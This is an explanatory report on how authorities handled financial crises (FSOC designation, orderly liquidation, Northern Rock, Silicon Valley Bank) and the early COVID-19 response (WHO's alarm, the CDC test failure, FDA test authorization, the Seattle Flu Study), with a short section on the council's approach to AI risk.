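The law also created a research body inside the Treasury, the Office of Financial Research, to collect data that no single regulator holds. It can subpoena a financial firm that refuses to provide data, whereas in August 2008 officials were afraid even to ask Lehman for its derivatives contracts. After new reporting rules took effect in 2025, the office found that cross-border repo, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, came to about $4.1 trillion, three times the earlier measure.

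The council can recommend that a regulator tighten its rules, but Federal Register (2026) describes these recommendations as nonbinding. Under section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the regulator must adopt the recommended standard or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not.

Pressure of this kind has worked at least once. After the 2008 run on money market funds, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, wanted stricter rules for the funds, but in August 2012 she could not win a majority of the commissioners. That November the council published draft recommendations under section 120. The SEC then returned to the subject and adopted new rules in 2014, six years after the run.

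A council in 2007 would have had a duty to look for gaps like the one around AIG's swaps, and it would have given the Fed's analysts a forum in which to challenge OTS. But it could not have made OTS examine the swaps sooner.

The council has also begun to rehearse emergencies. In June 2025 it held an exercise with the Treasury's cybersecurity office on disruption at firms that clear and settle payments and trades, and in spring 2026 officials held another on simultaneous shocks from several hostile countries or groups. One of the council's committees has worked out which member agencies' powers would apply if several clearing firms failed at once, which nobody had done for Lehman before its final weekend.

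### Designation, from four firms to none

Designation is the council's decision to put a firm that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. If the power had existed in 2007, the council could have moved AIG from OTS to Federal Reserve supervision. The law allows designation if serious financial distress at the firm, or the firm's size, connections or activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members then in office must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, which means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled.

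The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It designated the insurers Prudential in September 2013 and MetLife in December 2014. The evaluation of MetLife took about seventeen months. The council's insurance expert voted against designating either Prudential or MetLife.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation. According to the minutes of the council's December meeting (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025), she ruled that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into distress, had not shown in enough detail how its distress would harm the financial system, and had not considered what designation would cost the company.

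Defenders of the designation replied that the law requires officials to assess what would happen if a firm were in distress, not how likely distress is. AIG supports their view. It held the highest credit rating until 2005, and an official then would have put its chance of failure close to zero. But MetLife also had a fair complaint, because almost any very large insurer looks dangerous if officials assume it is collapsing. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018.

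By then the council was releasing the other firms itself. It released GE Capital in June 2016, after the firm had sold most of its assets and cut its short-term borrowing. Supporters of designation consider this a success because the firm became less dangerous in order to escape stricter supervision, though General Electric also had business reasons to shrink its finance arm. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reported that the council had not designated a firm in more than a decade. Under a separate power, the council named eight payment, clearing and settlement firms as systemically important in 2012, and all eight still have that status.

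Since 2018 the dispute has been about the council's guidance on how it will use the power. That guidance has changed direction with each change of party in the White House.

| Year | Main approach | Cost-benefit analysis first? | What counts as a threat to stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Look first at risky activities across a market, and designate a firm only if that fails | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |
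| 2023 | Use whichever tool suits the risk | No | Events that could substantially impair the financial system's support for the economy |
| 2026 (proposed) | Return to activities first | Yes | Severe damage to the economy |

The case for starting with activities is that many firms often take the same risk, and if the council designates only one of them, its rivals can take over the business without the extra supervision. Existing regulators also know their industries better than the council. But the approach depends on those regulators having the power and the will to act, and the council can only ask them to. With AIG's swaps, state regulators lacked the power and OTS lacked the will. The 2019 guidance did allow for regulators lacking the power, since it reserved designation for rare cases such as a firm whose products fall outside any regulator's authority.

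Janet Yellen, who chaired the council as Treasury Secretary in 2023, objected that the 2019 process could take six years, too long to stop an emerging danger. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed the 2019 hurdles. The council still designated no firms under the new guidance, so the slow procedure cannot have been the only obstacle. Members have little reason to start another designation when one has already failed in court and the next administration may reverse their work.

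Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2026) for 25 March record the debate over proposed guidance on designating nonbank firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the four early designations had exposed the weakness of singling out firms. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, said it is extremely difficult to project how the failure of such varied companies would spread, and he doubted that rules written for large banks would suit them. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, thought the power itself was a mistake that only Congress could correct. Jonathan Gould, who now supervises national banks, had worked for MetLife during its designation and called the government's conduct among the most egregious abuses of power he had seen. Fed chair Jerome Powell also supported a very high bar for designation. The council voted unanimously to publish the proposal, according to The MortgagePoint's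 *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026).

The proposal would restore the 2019 text and add to it. The council could write to an agency about a risk and request a written answer by a set date. Firms would get an "off-ramp", a period in which to fix a problem before the council designates them. The council would also treat burdensome regulation as a possible risk to financial stability. The off-ramp makes sense as a way to make firms safer, because GE Capital's retreat was the best result that designation produced. But it would lengthen a process that was already too slow for a sudden crisis.

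In July 2026 the council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). Until the council adopts a replacement, the 2023 guidance remains in effect. No designated firm is under Fed supervision today, so if a large financial firm outside banking got into trouble, the Fed might know little about it.

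### Closing a firm like Lehman

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act contains the new closing power, known as the orderly liquidation authority. It works in five steps.

1. The boards of the Fed and the FDIC each recommend closure by a two-thirds vote. If the firm is mainly a securities broker, as Lehman was, the SEC votes instead of the FDIC's board.
2. The Treasury Secretary consults the president and decides whether the firm is failing, whether its bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and whether any private rescue is available.
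3. If the firm's directors object, the Secretary goes to a federal court in Washington. The court has 24 hours to rule, and if it does not, the closure goes ahead.
4. The FDIC takes over the firm as receiver, removes the managers responsible, and makes shareholders and then creditors bear the losses.
5. The FDIC may borrow from the Treasury to keep essential operations running. It repays the loan by selling the firm's assets and, if they fall short, by charging other large financial firms.

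With this power, Cox and Baxter would not have had to leave the decision to Lehman's board. The law also stops trading partners from cancelling derivatives for one business day, which gives the FDIC time to move the contracts to a sound firm. Lehman's trading partners had cancelled theirs at once. But foreign courts do not have to respect the pause, and much of Lehman's trading was in London. Large banks have since agreed to write the pause into their contracts.

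In 2011 the FDIC estimated that Lehman's ordinary creditors would have recovered 97 cents on the dollar under the new power, compared with the about 20 cents it expected them to recover in the bankruptcy. The 97-cent figure deserves little weight, because the FDIC was judging its own new authority and assumed that officials would have prepared well in advance and found a buyer.

Nobody has used the power yet. Its opponents call it a standing bailout fund, because the FDIC could use Treasury money to pay some creditors more than a bankruptcy court would. The House of Representatives voted to repeal it in 2017. The following year, the Treasury recommended keeping it as a last resort alongside a better bankruptcy procedure. That is reasonable, because bankruptcy courts cannot lend a collapsing firm billions of dollars over a weekend. The three required consents are a more practical worry, because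 all of them would have to come within a day or two, and one refusal would leave the firm in ordinary bankruptcy.

The FDIC's preferred method is to take over only the parent company. Its subsidiaries, including the banks and brokers, would stay open under a new parent, and the old parent's shareholders and bondholders would absorb the losses. The Fed therefore requires the parents of the largest banks to issue enough long-term debt to make this possible.

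The law also makes large banking groups write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. Each plan must show how the group could go through bankruptcy quickly without damaging the rest of the financial system. The Fed and the FDIC review the plans, and if both find one not credible, they can impose tougher requirements and eventually make the group sell businesses. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. They also rejected Wells Fargo's revised plan, and that December they barred the bank from setting up new international banking units until it improved the plan.

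Living wills require a firm to map its legal entities, contracts and cash, and they have led banks to simplify their structures. But each plan describes one kind of failure under one set of assumptions. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which a group must automatically file a plan from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion.

### A narrower lending power, and March 2020

Congress also rewrote section 13(3), so the Fed may now lend under it only through a programme open to many borrowers, and may not design a programme to save one failing company. The Fed must refuse insolvent borrowers, obtain the Treasury Secretary's approval in advance and report to Congress within seven days. A 2015 Fed rule requires at least five firms to be eligible for any programme. The AIG loan would now be unlawful, and officials would have to close the firm under Title II instead.

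Supporters of these limits argue that bankers take fewer risks if they do not expect a rescue, and that elected officials ought to share responsibility for lending public money. Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson accept some of this, but have argued since leaving office that Congress took away tools that officials will need in a future panic. They may be right about the sudden failure of a single firm.

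The panic of March 2020 was of a different kind. As COVID-19 closed businesses, investors sold almost everything for cash, and money market funds suffered another run. The SEC's 2014 reform made the run worse. It let a fund charge fees or halt withdrawals once its easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. Because this threshold was public, investors withdrew fastest from the funds approaching it, to get their money out before withdrawals were halted. The SEC removed the trigger in 2023.

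Between 17 and 23 March 2020 the Fed announced programmes to support short-term company debt, securities dealers, money market funds and, for the first time, corporate bonds. The Treasury approved each programme and put up money to absorb losses. On 27 March Congress provided up to $454 billion more for such programmes and temporarily lifted a 2008 ban on Treasury guarantees for money market funds. Borrowing costs for large companies began to fall as soon as the Fed announced the bond programme, weeks before it bought any bonds. It eventually bought only about $14 billion of them.

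Everyone was hit at once, so the rule against rescuing single firms did not get in the way. Needing the Treasury's approval did not slow the Fed either, because Powell and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin agreed. But that November, Mnuchin refused to extend several programmes beyond the end of the year and asked for the unused money back, while the Fed said publicly that it would rather keep all the programmes. By then the panic was over and the disagreement had little effect, but in March it could have been disastrous.

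### Northern Rock and the British repair

In 2007 three British authorities shared responsibility for financial stability under a written agreement, and none was in charge of the other two. The FSA supervised each bank, the Bank of England monitored the system as a whole and could lend, and the Treasury controlled public money.

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank in the north-east of England, got most of its funding from financial markets rather than savers. Those markets seized up on 9 August 2007, and within days the bank warned the FSA that it was in trouble. The authorities spent the next month looking for a buyer. Lloyds TSB was interested but wanted a very large loan from the Bank of England, which the authorities would not provide. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. By morning customers were queuing outside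 its branches, in Britain's first run on a high-street bank since the nineteenth century. Deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so savers with more than £2,000 had reason to withdraw their money. The run eased after Darling announced on 17 September that the government would guarantee the deposits.

A parliamentary committee found that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had failed in its duty to supervise Northern Rock, and that nobody had clearly been in charge of the response. When members asked Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, who was in charge, he asked them to define the term. Britain had no special procedure for closing a bank. After rejecting two private bids, the government nationalised Northern Rock under an emergency law in February 2008, six months after the first warning.

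The Banking Act 2009 created a permanent procedure for failing banks. Once the supervisor decides that a bank is failing and unlikely to recover, the Bank of England can sell it, transfer it to a temporary "bridge" bank or put it into a special insolvency process that pays out insured deposits quickly. The Bank of England chooses the method after consulting the supervisor and the Treasury. The Treasury controls any public money and decides whether to nationalize the bank. In March 2009 the authorities used the new powers to sell most of Dunfermline Building Society to a competitor over a weekend.

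Parliament then abolished the FSA in 2013 and moved bank supervision into the Bank of England, while a separate regulator took over regulating the conduct of firms and markets. It also set up a Financial Policy Committee within the Bank. Unlike the American council, this committee can give both regulators binding directions on certain matters, such as how much capital banks must hold.

Critics of the British arrangement worry that it gives one institution too much authority. If the Bank of England supervises a bank badly, it also decides when to close that bank and how to explain the failure. In the United States, the FDIC could at least press OTS, Washington Mutual's supervisor, to lower the bank's rating.

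### Silicon Valley Bank: one weekend, two countries

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, tested both systems on the same days in March 2023. The bank had $209 billion in assets and had put much of its money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90 per cent of its deposits belonged to customers with balances above the $250,000 insurance limit.

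On Wednesday 8 March Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, more than twice what Washington Mutual had lost in eight days, and by the next morning they had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more. The bank tried on Thursday to move securities to the Fed to borrow against them, but it had not prepared for this and could not complete the transfers in time. California's bank regulator closed it on Friday morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

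The FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, which meant that depositors above the limit would probably take losses. The systemic risk exception, created in 1991, lets the FDIC protect them if the normal method would seriously damage the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's board must recommend the exception in writing, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the president. A liquidation under Title II requires almost the same consents.

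All of them arrived by Sunday evening, 12 March. The exception also covered Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day after a run. With the Treasury's approval, the Fed used section 13(3) to offer every eligible bank loans against the face value of its bonds. On Monday depositors at both failed banks could use all their money. The FDIC found a buyer for Silicon Valley Bank two weeks later. It first estimated its loss at about $20 billion, and the law required it to charge the banking industry for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors.

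The British subsidiary was a separate bank with about £6.7 billion in deposits. On Friday evening the Bank of England announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency, because it judged that the subsidiary had no critical role in the financial system. Insolvency would have paid most depositors only up to £85,000. Over the weekend, technology companies warned ministers that many of them would be unable to pay their staff. Early on Monday the Bank of England used its 2009 powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1, with no public money and no losses for depositors. The Treasury had to relax the rules that separate HSBC's retail bank from its other businesses so that the retail bank could buy it.

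The British result was cheaper and neater, but the British case was also easier. HSBC could absorb the subsidiary easily, and later recorded a gain of about $1.5 billion on it. The failed American bank was perhaps twenty times as large, and no other American bank was ready to take it on in two days. Britain's single authority also started with the wrong plan and had to reverse it in about sixty hours, after outsiders brought it information about the start-ups.

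The American approvals caused little delay because the officials agreed by Sunday. If any one of them had refused, the normal rule would have applied, large depositors would have lost money, and more runs would probably have followed on Monday. That default protects the insurance fund from a rash decision, but it works poorly in a panic.

Supervisors lost much more time before March. The Fed supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and 31 of its supervisory findings were still open when the bank failed. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, concluded in an April 2023 review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough and that looser rules for banks of that size had contributed to the failure. The bank had filed its first failure plan with the FDIC in December 2022, three months before it closed. Its parent company did not have to file a living will.

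### GAO on the council and its members

In 2014, GAO found that the council had assessed firms for designation based only on financial distress, not on their activities. The council might therefore have missed firms that endangered the system without being close to failure.

A broader GAO review in 2016 described American financial regulation as fragmented and complex, with several agencies responsible for similar firms and products. GAO found that the Fed and the Office of Financial Research each monitored risks across the system without clearly dividing the work. It also judged that the council's powers did not match its mission. The council could designate a firm, but it could only make recommendations about a risk spread across many firms. GAO asked Congress to consider reducing the overlaps and strengthening the council's powers. Ten years later, the council's members still come from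 the same agencies.

After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, GAO reported that Fed and FDIC staff had identified problems at the two banks but had been slow to escalate them. It also repeated its 2011 recommendation that supervisors add warning signs other than capital to the prompt corrective action rule. Like Washington Mutual, Silicon Valley Bank reported enough capital to count as well-capitalized until shortly before it failed. Merging agencies would not correct that rule, whose triggers could be changed without a merger.

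### The council and artificial intelligence

The council first listed AI as a risk in its annual report of December 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). It cited cyber risks and errors in the models that banks rely on. At a meeting in December 2025, it announced an AI working group to help regulators use AI, identify rules that discourage financial firms from using it responsibly, and assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. Only the last of these tasks concerns danger. Bessent told the meeting that a short-sighted focus on safety could stop the financial sector from making full use of AI.

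The U.S. Department of the Treasury held four discussions with firms and regulators between March and May 2026. Its *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) mainly emphasized faster adoption of AI. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council, argued there that reluctance to innovate can endanger financial stability. She has a point about defence, because a bank that cannot use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems may be easier to attack.

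At the April discussion on cybersecurity, participants asked federal agencies for more consistent rules on reporting incidents and for clarity about which incidents to report. They said firms would report sooner if agencies did not punish those that reported. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) also records their complaint that suppliers may adopt AI tools without telling the banks that depend on them. A bank cannot report an AI incident in a supplier's system if it does not know the supplier uses AI.

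Council members discussed AI risks again on 6 May and received a briefing from the working group in July. On 6 August Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would give the council duties concerning AI in the financial sector. At its 29 September meeting the council approved a $9.3 million budget for the coming fiscal year (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring*, 2026).

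The council's legal mandate is wider than its powers. It must identify risks to financial stability even when they arise outside the financial industry, which would include an AI system that could break into the payment network. But it can designate only a company whose financial activities account for at least 85 per cent of its revenue or assets, and an AI developer does not come close to that. If the council learned that a new model threatened the banks, it could warn its members, and they could tell banks to strengthen their defences. Neither the council nor its members could use their banking powers to make the developer withhold the model.

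## The first weeks of COVID-19: the international alarm and the American test

In February 2020 American health officials could not tell how many people had caught COVID-19, because hardly any laboratory in the country had a working test. Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan had spotted the disease two months earlier, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, had already declared an international emergency. American regulators in the 2008 financial crisis had at least been able to count the money leaving a failing firm.

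The World Health Organization's emergency declaration on 30 January required almost nothing of governments. Five days later the US health secretary made a declaration meant to get new tests into use faster, but it held back laboratories that had their own tests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learn of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan |
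| 10 January 2020 | China publishes the genome of the new virus |
| 20 January | CDC confirms the first American case, in Washington State |
| 22–23 January | WHO's expert committee divides, and WHO declares no emergency |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 31 January | The US health secretary declares a public health emergency |
| 4 February | He opens the way for emergency authorization of tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes CDC's |
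| 10 February | CDC tells FDA that ten laboratories cannot get the test to work properly |
| 21 February | FDA learns that only seven public health laboratories are using it |
| 26 February | FDA lets laboratories leave out a faulty component |
| 28 February | CDC has sent out a corrected kit |
| 29 February | FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before it reviews them |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
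| 16 March | FDA extends the new policy to commercial manufacturers |

### How WHO raises the alarm

The international alarm is based on the International Health Regulations, binding rules that 196 countries had accepted by 2020. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after an earlier coronavirus, SARS, had spread from China to more than two dozen countries. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak that may threaten other countries. If WHO hears of an outbreak some other way, it can ask the government about it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO cannot send investigators into a country without that country's consent.

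WHO's office in China found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority on 31 December. WHO asked for details on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied them on 3 January.

Only WHO's director-general, at the time Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Before deciding, he consults a committee of outside experts, but they cannot overrule him.

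The committee met on 22 January and split roughly in half. It met again the next day, as the authorities closed off Wuhan, and was still divided. China had reported fewer than 600 cases, only a handful had appeared abroad, and nobody had yet documented the virus passing from person to person outside China. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency. They also disliked having no level of warning below a full emergency. Tedros held off. A week later China had nearly 8,000 cases and 18 other countries had 83 between them, some caught locally. The committee now recommended a declaration, and Tedros made one that day.

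The members who wanted to wait had a reasonable reading of thin evidence. But the test in the regulations is whether an event puts other countries at risk, and an expert could have concluded that this one did before the virus had spread abroad. A committee that waits for proof of spread will declare late, after the virus has reached other countries.

The declaration allowed Tedros to issue "temporary recommendations". WHO advised countries to look for cases, isolate patients, trace their contacts and share data, and not to restrict travel or trade. The declaration was a trigger, in the sense used for the American agencies, but it created no duty to act. Governments could ignore the advice without penalty, and their binding duties, such as explaining to WHO within 48 hours any measure that seriously disrupted international travel, applied with or without a declaration.

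At the request of WHO's member states, Tedros appointed the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review how the pandemic had been handled. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), credited Wuhan's clinicians with spotting the unusual cases quickly, but judged the formal procedures for notifying WHO and declaring an emergency "much too slow". According to Common Dreams (2021), the panel thought WHO should have declared the emergency on 22 January.

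Governments then wasted more time than the committee had. The panel found that too many of them took a "wait and see" approach for a month after the declaration. UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* reports that the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". If most governments did little in the four weeks after the alarm, sounding it a week earlier would probably have changed little on its own.

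The panel went further and concluded that the pandemic had been preventable. Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) cites as evidence the low death tolls in several countries that acted right after the declaration. Those death tolls are good evidence that early action protected the countries that took it, but weaker evidence that early action everywhere would have stopped the virus. It was already spreading in China, and some of the successful countries were helped by being islands or by having fought SARS.

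The panel also counted the failure to restrict travel among the shortcomings of early 2020, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). Yet a government that closed its borders in the first week of February was going against WHO's own recommendations.

### The American test and its failure

The United States acted on the news from Wuhan, and its first task was to make a test. The test detects the virus's genetic material on a swab from the nose or throat. The virus carries its genes as RNA, so a laboratory first copies any RNA in the sample into DNA. It then adds primers, short strands of DNA that attach only to chosen stretches of the viral genome, and runs the mixture through cycles of heating and cooling. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one strand into about a billion. Other short strands, called probes,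 attach to the copies and give off light. If the light passes a threshold within a set number of cycles, the result is positive.

CDC's kit had four components. N1 and N2 tested for the new virus. N3 tested for any virus in the family that includes SARS, in case the new virus mutated, and the fourth checked that the swab had picked up human cells.

The method multiplies tiny traces, so contamination can easily spoil it. A speck of viral DNA in the kit's own ingredients can make the test come out positive even on pure water. Each laboratory that received the kit therefore had to try it on known samples before using it on patients.

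CDC and FDA both belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Office of Inspector General investigated the kit. Its report, *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), traces the work to a laboratory of two or three scientists with a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000. The laboratory studied respiratory viruses other than influenza and had never been set up to manufacture anything. CDC's influenza laboratory, which makes a new flu test every year, had written procedures for doing so, but they were specific to influenza. The lead scientist on the COVID-19 test had to write new ones while developing it.

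On 15 January the lead scientist told managers that the work needed about 20 more people. The laboratory got about 13, some of them part-time. Staff recalled the scientist calling other parts of CDC and pleading for help.

The scientists also had no virus to check the test against, only the published genome, so they needed synthetic viral material. Outside manufacturers could not start making it for at least two weeks, so the scientists turned to another CDC laboratory. That laboratory was already making the kit's primers and probes, and would normally never produce viral material in the same space at the same time. Under pressure, it agreed and took precautions against contamination.

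The checks that should have caught a mistake in the test kit were disorganized. CDC kept records in two incompatible systems, so staff could not tell current procedures from drafts and obsolete ones. The agency ended up with about four versions of its quality checks: one for the trial batch, one in its application to FDA, one for its own certification office, and one in the instructions to the laboratories receiving the kit. It sent kits to 110 public health laboratories before completing the checks, and noticed a discrepancy only after shipping them.

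Nobody senior was supervising the science behind the test, even after CDC's leaders took over the response. On 21 January CDC moved the response from one of its centres to an agency-wide command, as it had planned to do in a large emergency. The new command had a laboratory task force, but it only passed progress reports between the scientists and CDC's leaders.

On 10 February ten laboratories were reporting trouble with N3, and two days later 26 were. By 15 February some had trouble with N1 as well. CDC needed another two weeks to distribute a working kit. An FDA official who visited CDC's laboratories after 21 February concluded that the design was sound and that the kit had become contaminated during manufacture. In December 2021 CDC's scientists published their own findings, which blamed contamination and a possible design flaw.

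According to *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (Sarata, 2021), a report for Congress, CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta could still test, and nearly all American testing went through it into early March. The country had no second source. WHO was distributing a different test, but CDC had decided to make its own, partly because the two were developed at the same time and partly because of American approval rules.

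### Why other laboratories waited for permission

In ordinary times, many American hospital, university and commercial laboratories design their own tests without asking FDA. FDA has long held that it could regulate these tests as medical devices, but for decades it mostly chose not to. Another part of HHS, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), certifies the laboratories and inspects their work.

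The emergency declaration changed this. Since 2004, the health secretary has been able to declare that an emergency justifies the use of unapproved medical products, and FDA can then authorize them one at a time. The disease must be serious, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. FDA must also find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. That is a lower standard than the "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" it normally requires. The health secretary, Alex Azar, made the declaration for COVID-19 tests on 4 February. FDA authorized CDC's test the same day, one day after receiving the complete application.

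This made it quicker for companies to bring test kits to market, but it created a new obstacle for laboratories testing their own patients. FDA usually tolerated tests that laboratories made for their own use without authorization, but it took the position that tests for the emergency disease needed it. Evans and Clayton quote one laboratory director who wanted to make a test that February and wrote that FDA "told us to stop".

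Meeting the lower standard was still hard. A laboratory needed samples of the virus to prove that its test worked, and most could not get suitable material until mid or late March. FDA also required applications on paper until it began accepting email in February. Many laboratories did not know they could apply, and FDA learned this only when they began writing to complain.

FDA was slow to see the shortage because it dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories using the tests. It had known since 10 February that CDC's kit was failing, but according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), officials assumed that dozens of public health laboratories had the kit working. Press reports made them doubt this, and when they asked CDC on 21 February, CDC "surprised FDA" by answering that only seven did, and assured them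 that this was enough.

The three agencies already had a joint task force for emergency tests. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics* credits it with helping laboratories put authorized tests into use. That help depended on having an authorized test that worked, and nobody had a plan in case the first one failed.

On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to let some of its members use their own tests immediately. On 29 February FDA changed its policy to let a qualified laboratory check its own test, notify FDA, start testing patients, and apply for authorization within 15 business days. By that day the country had tested only a few hundred people, according to a newspaper report that Sarata quotes. Seven laboratories notified FDA in the first week, and 65 had done so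 by late March. Manufacturers working from CDC's design also released more than a million tests in the first week of March.

FDA may never have had the authority over laboratories' own tests that it was relaxing. *Deadly Delay*, by two legal scholars (Evans and Clayton, 2020), argues that Congress let FDA authorize products in an emergency but never gave it control over the services of professional laboratories, which fall to CMS. Evans and Clayton compare a laboratory's own test to reading glasses that a doctor makes to use while writing prescriptions, which help with treatment but which nobody thinks FDA should approve. They concede that such tests seem to fit the law's wording on medical devices, and that CMS inspects laboratories only every two years, so an inspector may not see a new test's data for months.

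Even if Evans and Clayton are right, few laboratories were likely to defy FDA during an epidemic to find out. HHS has also changed its position. In August 2020 it announced in a single paragraph that FDA could not require advance review of tests made and used in one laboratory. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Federal Policy Change on Lab-Developed Tests Highlights Need for Legislative Reform* (2020) objected that this removed a protection for patients and asked Congress to give FDA clear authority. HHS withdrew the announcement in 2021. In May 2024 FDA issued a rule to phase out its traditional tolerance of such tests (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025.

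The August announcement suggests that divided authority alone does not explain the delay. CDC, FDA and CMS all answered to the same secretary. HHS overruled FDA in a single paragraph in August, and it could have done so in February. Although leadership of the wider federal response was changing hands, the department had one person in command. The secretary needed somebody to report that testing had stalled.

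### What the regulators feared

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's medical devices centre, and Timothy Stenzel, who was responsible for diagnostic tests there, explained in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020) why the agency's officials wanted to check tests first. A false negative sends an infected person back to family and work, and a false positive puts a healthy person into quarantine and wastes contact tracers' time.

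They illustrate this with a very good test that detects 98 per cent of infections and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of uninfected people. If a country tests 5 million people and 1 per cent of them, or 50,000, are infected, the test finds 49,000 infections and misses 1,000. It also flags 49,500 of the 4.95 million uninfected people, so slightly more than half of the positive results are wrong. A less accurate test would make far more errors.

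Shuren and Stenzel wrote that the policy of 29 February had put laboratories "on the honor system". FDA later analysed 125 applications from laboratories and found design or validation problems in 82. Of the seven laboratories that notified FDA in the first week, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had design or validation problems.

FDA had a worse experience with antibody tests, which detect past infection. On 16 March it let developers sell them without authorization if they checked the tests and notified FDA. By the end of April more than 150 were on the market. Some worked badly, and others were sold with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection or had FDA's approval. FDA tightened the rules in May and had removed 167 antibody tests from its permitted list by November. Its officials later called the March policy flawed.

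These figures justify much of FDA's caution. But a validation problem means that a laboratory had not properly shown that its test worked, and some of those tests may have given correct results. FDA helped most of these laboratories fix their problems while they continued testing. The test that did the most harm in February was CDC's, which FDA had reviewed and authorized. That review covered the test's design and data, but the contamination arose in manufacturing.

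For the next epidemic, Shuren and Stenzel want the government to choose a handful of good test designs early and have several manufacturers produce them in bulk, instead of reviewing scores of competing tests. That would have suited February 2020 much better than relying on one kit made in the CDC's own laboratories, because if one design or manufacturer failed, the others could still supply tests. The plan would still depend on federal officials starting early enough and on getting samples of the virus.

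In March 2022, CDC set up its own board to review new tests before they leave the agency, with at least three scientists who did not work on the test. The inspector general found no such independent check in 2020.

### The Seattle Flu Study

Local researchers found the virus by testing without permission. The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers to learn how influenza moves through a city. Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor at the University of Washington, was one of its leaders. Evans and Clayton recount that the study's laboratory was preparing in late January to test the swabs for the new coronavirus, but on 16 February it received an order to stop because it lacked FDA approval. The research laboratory also lacked the federal certificate needed to report results to patients, and the volunteers had signed up for a study of flu.

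The team began testing anyway on 25 February. Within days it found the virus in a teenager who lived north of Seattle and had not travelled recently. The researchers told health officials, and the state laboratory confirmed the result on 28 February. Trevor Bedford, a geneticist working with the study, compared the genome of the teenager's virus with one from the first known American patient, who had fallen ill in the same county in January. The genomes were so alike that he concluded the virus had been spreading unnoticed for about six weeks. Later genetic studies made a separate, more recent arrival look more likely, but the teenager had still caught the virus locally, in an area where officials knew of no spread.

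Official testing was beginning to find such cases too. On 26 February CDC confirmed an infection in a California patient with no known exposure, whose doctors had waited days for a test because the case did not meet CDC's criteria. On 29 February Washington State announced an outbreak at a nursing home near Seattle. The flu study therefore sped up the discovery very little. If it had started when it was ready, it might have found the virus a week or more earlier, though few people were infected then and its swabs covered only a small part of the population.

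There is still a strong case for letting a second body look for the virus, because the study was cheap, already running, and not bound by the official criteria that delayed the California patient's test. CDC was testing mainly people with a known link to China or to another patient, so it was unlikely to find anyone who had caught the virus from a stranger in Seattle. The study tested people with a cough, whether or not they had such a link.

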